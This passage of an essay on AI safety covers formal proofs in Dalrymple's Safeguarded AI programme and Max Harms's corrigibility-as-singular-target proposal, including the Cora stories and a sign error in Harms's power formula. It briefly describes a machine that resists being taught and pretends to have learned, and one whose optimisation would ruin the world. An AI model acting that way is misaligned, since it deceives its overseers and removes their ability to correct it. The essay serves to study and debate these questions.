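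Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme ends in late 2027 and probably won't test the original idea on anything like the factory, though none of this shows that the idea was wrong.

Software is a sensible place to start, because a mathematical model of a program can match the real program very closely. Ammann points to an American military research programme in which software with proofs of correctness withstood determined attacks, including attacks on a helicopter with people aboard. She also notes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully.

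Proof works best in pure mathematics, because it doesn't rely on a model of the physical world that might leave something out. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system it hadn't released. According to The Next Web, many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can accept such a result without following the proof, as long as they confirm that the formal statement means what it seems to mean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

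The manuscripts make the third step of Dalrymple's proposal look much more realistic than it did a few years ago, since an AI can evidently produce many proofs that a computer can check. But the manuscripts provide no evidence about the first step. To use a theorem about the factory, people would still have to find out whether the theorem's assumptions about how molecules behave are true.

### A machine that adds its own safeguards

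People have to think of each limit and each line of a specification in advance. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would rather build a machine that comes up with safeguards by itself. His proposal, "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), is to design AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them (Potham and Harms, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, 2025).

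This is general corrigibility, which has to hold in every situation, including ones that nobody foresaw. A machine that is corrigible only for one task has the safeguards its builders gave it. Harms thinks that a machine with the single goal of keeping people able to correct it would work out the rest. He illustrates this with stories about a machine called Cora and its operator, Prince:

- Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room and blows it out. Prince can easily light it again if she was wrong, but nobody can restore the wax. She tells him what she did.
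- Prince asks for drawings of cats. Cora realises that she could make more of them by building a factory, but she doesn't, because Prince would find a factory hard to reverse.
- In an automated test, Cora is supposed to break into a computer that turns out not to respond. She could get in by taking over a second computer that nobody told her to attack. She thinks this is probably what Prince wants, but she isn't sure and can't ask him, so she reports the problem and leaves the second computer alone.

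Nobody gave Cora separate rules about reversible actions, side effects or authorised scope. If the factory's machine reasoned this way, it might refuse to release a gas simply because nobody could get it back, and tell the operator why. That would warn her about the atmosphere even if neither she nor the machine knew any ozone chemistry.

Harms wants corrigibility to be the machine's only goal because a second goal would compete with it. If the machine also had the goal of making diamonds, for example, it could always spend its time and money on making another diamond instead of becoming a little easier to correct. With corrigibility as its only goal, it would have no reason to protect its own flaws. Harms therefore hoped that a nearly corrigible machine would help its builders make it fully corrigible, so that they could start with an imperfect version and improve it.

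One commenter preferred to start with a machine that reliably shuts down and add other safeguards as gaps appeared. Harms compared this to making an animal by building each organ separately and then assembling them. He argued that a machine whose only goal was to stay easy to shut down would resist attempts to teach it anything else, and might pretend to have learned.

He has since become more doubtful. *0. CAST*, the introduction to his original proposal, now has a note saying that his mathematical version of corrigibility "failed catastrophically". He had tried to define how much power a person has, so that a machine could maximise it. The formula compares two imaginary cases:

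power = (result when her actions express values *v*, though she really holds others) − (result when her actions express the values she really holds).

Values *v* decide how good both results are. Harms expected the machine to score highest by always serving the values her actions expressed. Suppose a result is worth 1 if the machine serves *v* and 0 if it serves unrelated values. Always obeying scores 1 − 0 = 1. But the machine could obey only when her actions and real values differ, and ruin the world when they match. If a ruined world is worth −10, this scores 1 − (−10) = 11. Real people's actions usually do match their values, so in practice the machine would ruin the world.

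The mistake is in a single minus sign, much like the reversed sign that design-space separation is meant to guard against. Harms found it the following year while working on a toy problem, and none of the researchers who had read the proposal seemed to have noticed it. He adds that few people had examined his mathematics closely. Even so, the missed error counts against Dalrymple's hope that people can check a specification, because Harms's formula fits on one line and a specification for the factory would be far longer.

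Harms is also less confident that builders could improve a nearly corrigible machine step by step. Two machines can behave almost equally well and be completely different inside, so the last improvement might require a new design. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that in the original version of this idea, nothing draws a machine towards corrigibility itself, and corrigibility only gives engineers the chance to keep improving the machine's other properties.

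He also doubts that builders would know what to fix. An engineer can adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops, but she learns whether she has fixed the fault only by using the engine. People can't safely test a superhuman machine that way. Harms now expects the visible signs of trouble to disappear long before the machine is truly corrigible, unless researchers develop a much better theory of how minds work.

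Harms still considers corrigibility the least bad goal, although he thinks it would almost certainly be wiser not to build such a machine yet. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, his former MIRI colleague Jeremy Gillen doubts that an early attempt at corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave any better. There is little evidence to settle the matter. Essentially nobody had tested the proposal experimentally when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025.

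Yudkowsky considered general corrigibility as a further principle for his limited machine. A machine with this property would understand why its operators want abort switches, and would invent the idea itself if they hadn't thought of it. It would have to realise that surprising behaviour might not help them, even if it was meant to make the machine easier to correct. The people in his story leave this principle out of anything they have to build in a hurry, because it is much harder to pin down than the others. If they could build a machine with such deep understanding and trust it, they would do better to build one that simply does good.

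Harms disagrees about the difficulty. He thinks corrigibility is a fairly simple idea that today's methods could teach, at least for familiar situations. But the factory isn't a familiar situation, and a corrigible machine would leave the important decisions to its operators. Prince knows what he wants when Cora asks him about a candle. But if she tells him that a reaction can't be stopped for six hours and that she is 99 percent sure it is safe, he can understand her and still have no better way than before to find out whether she is right.
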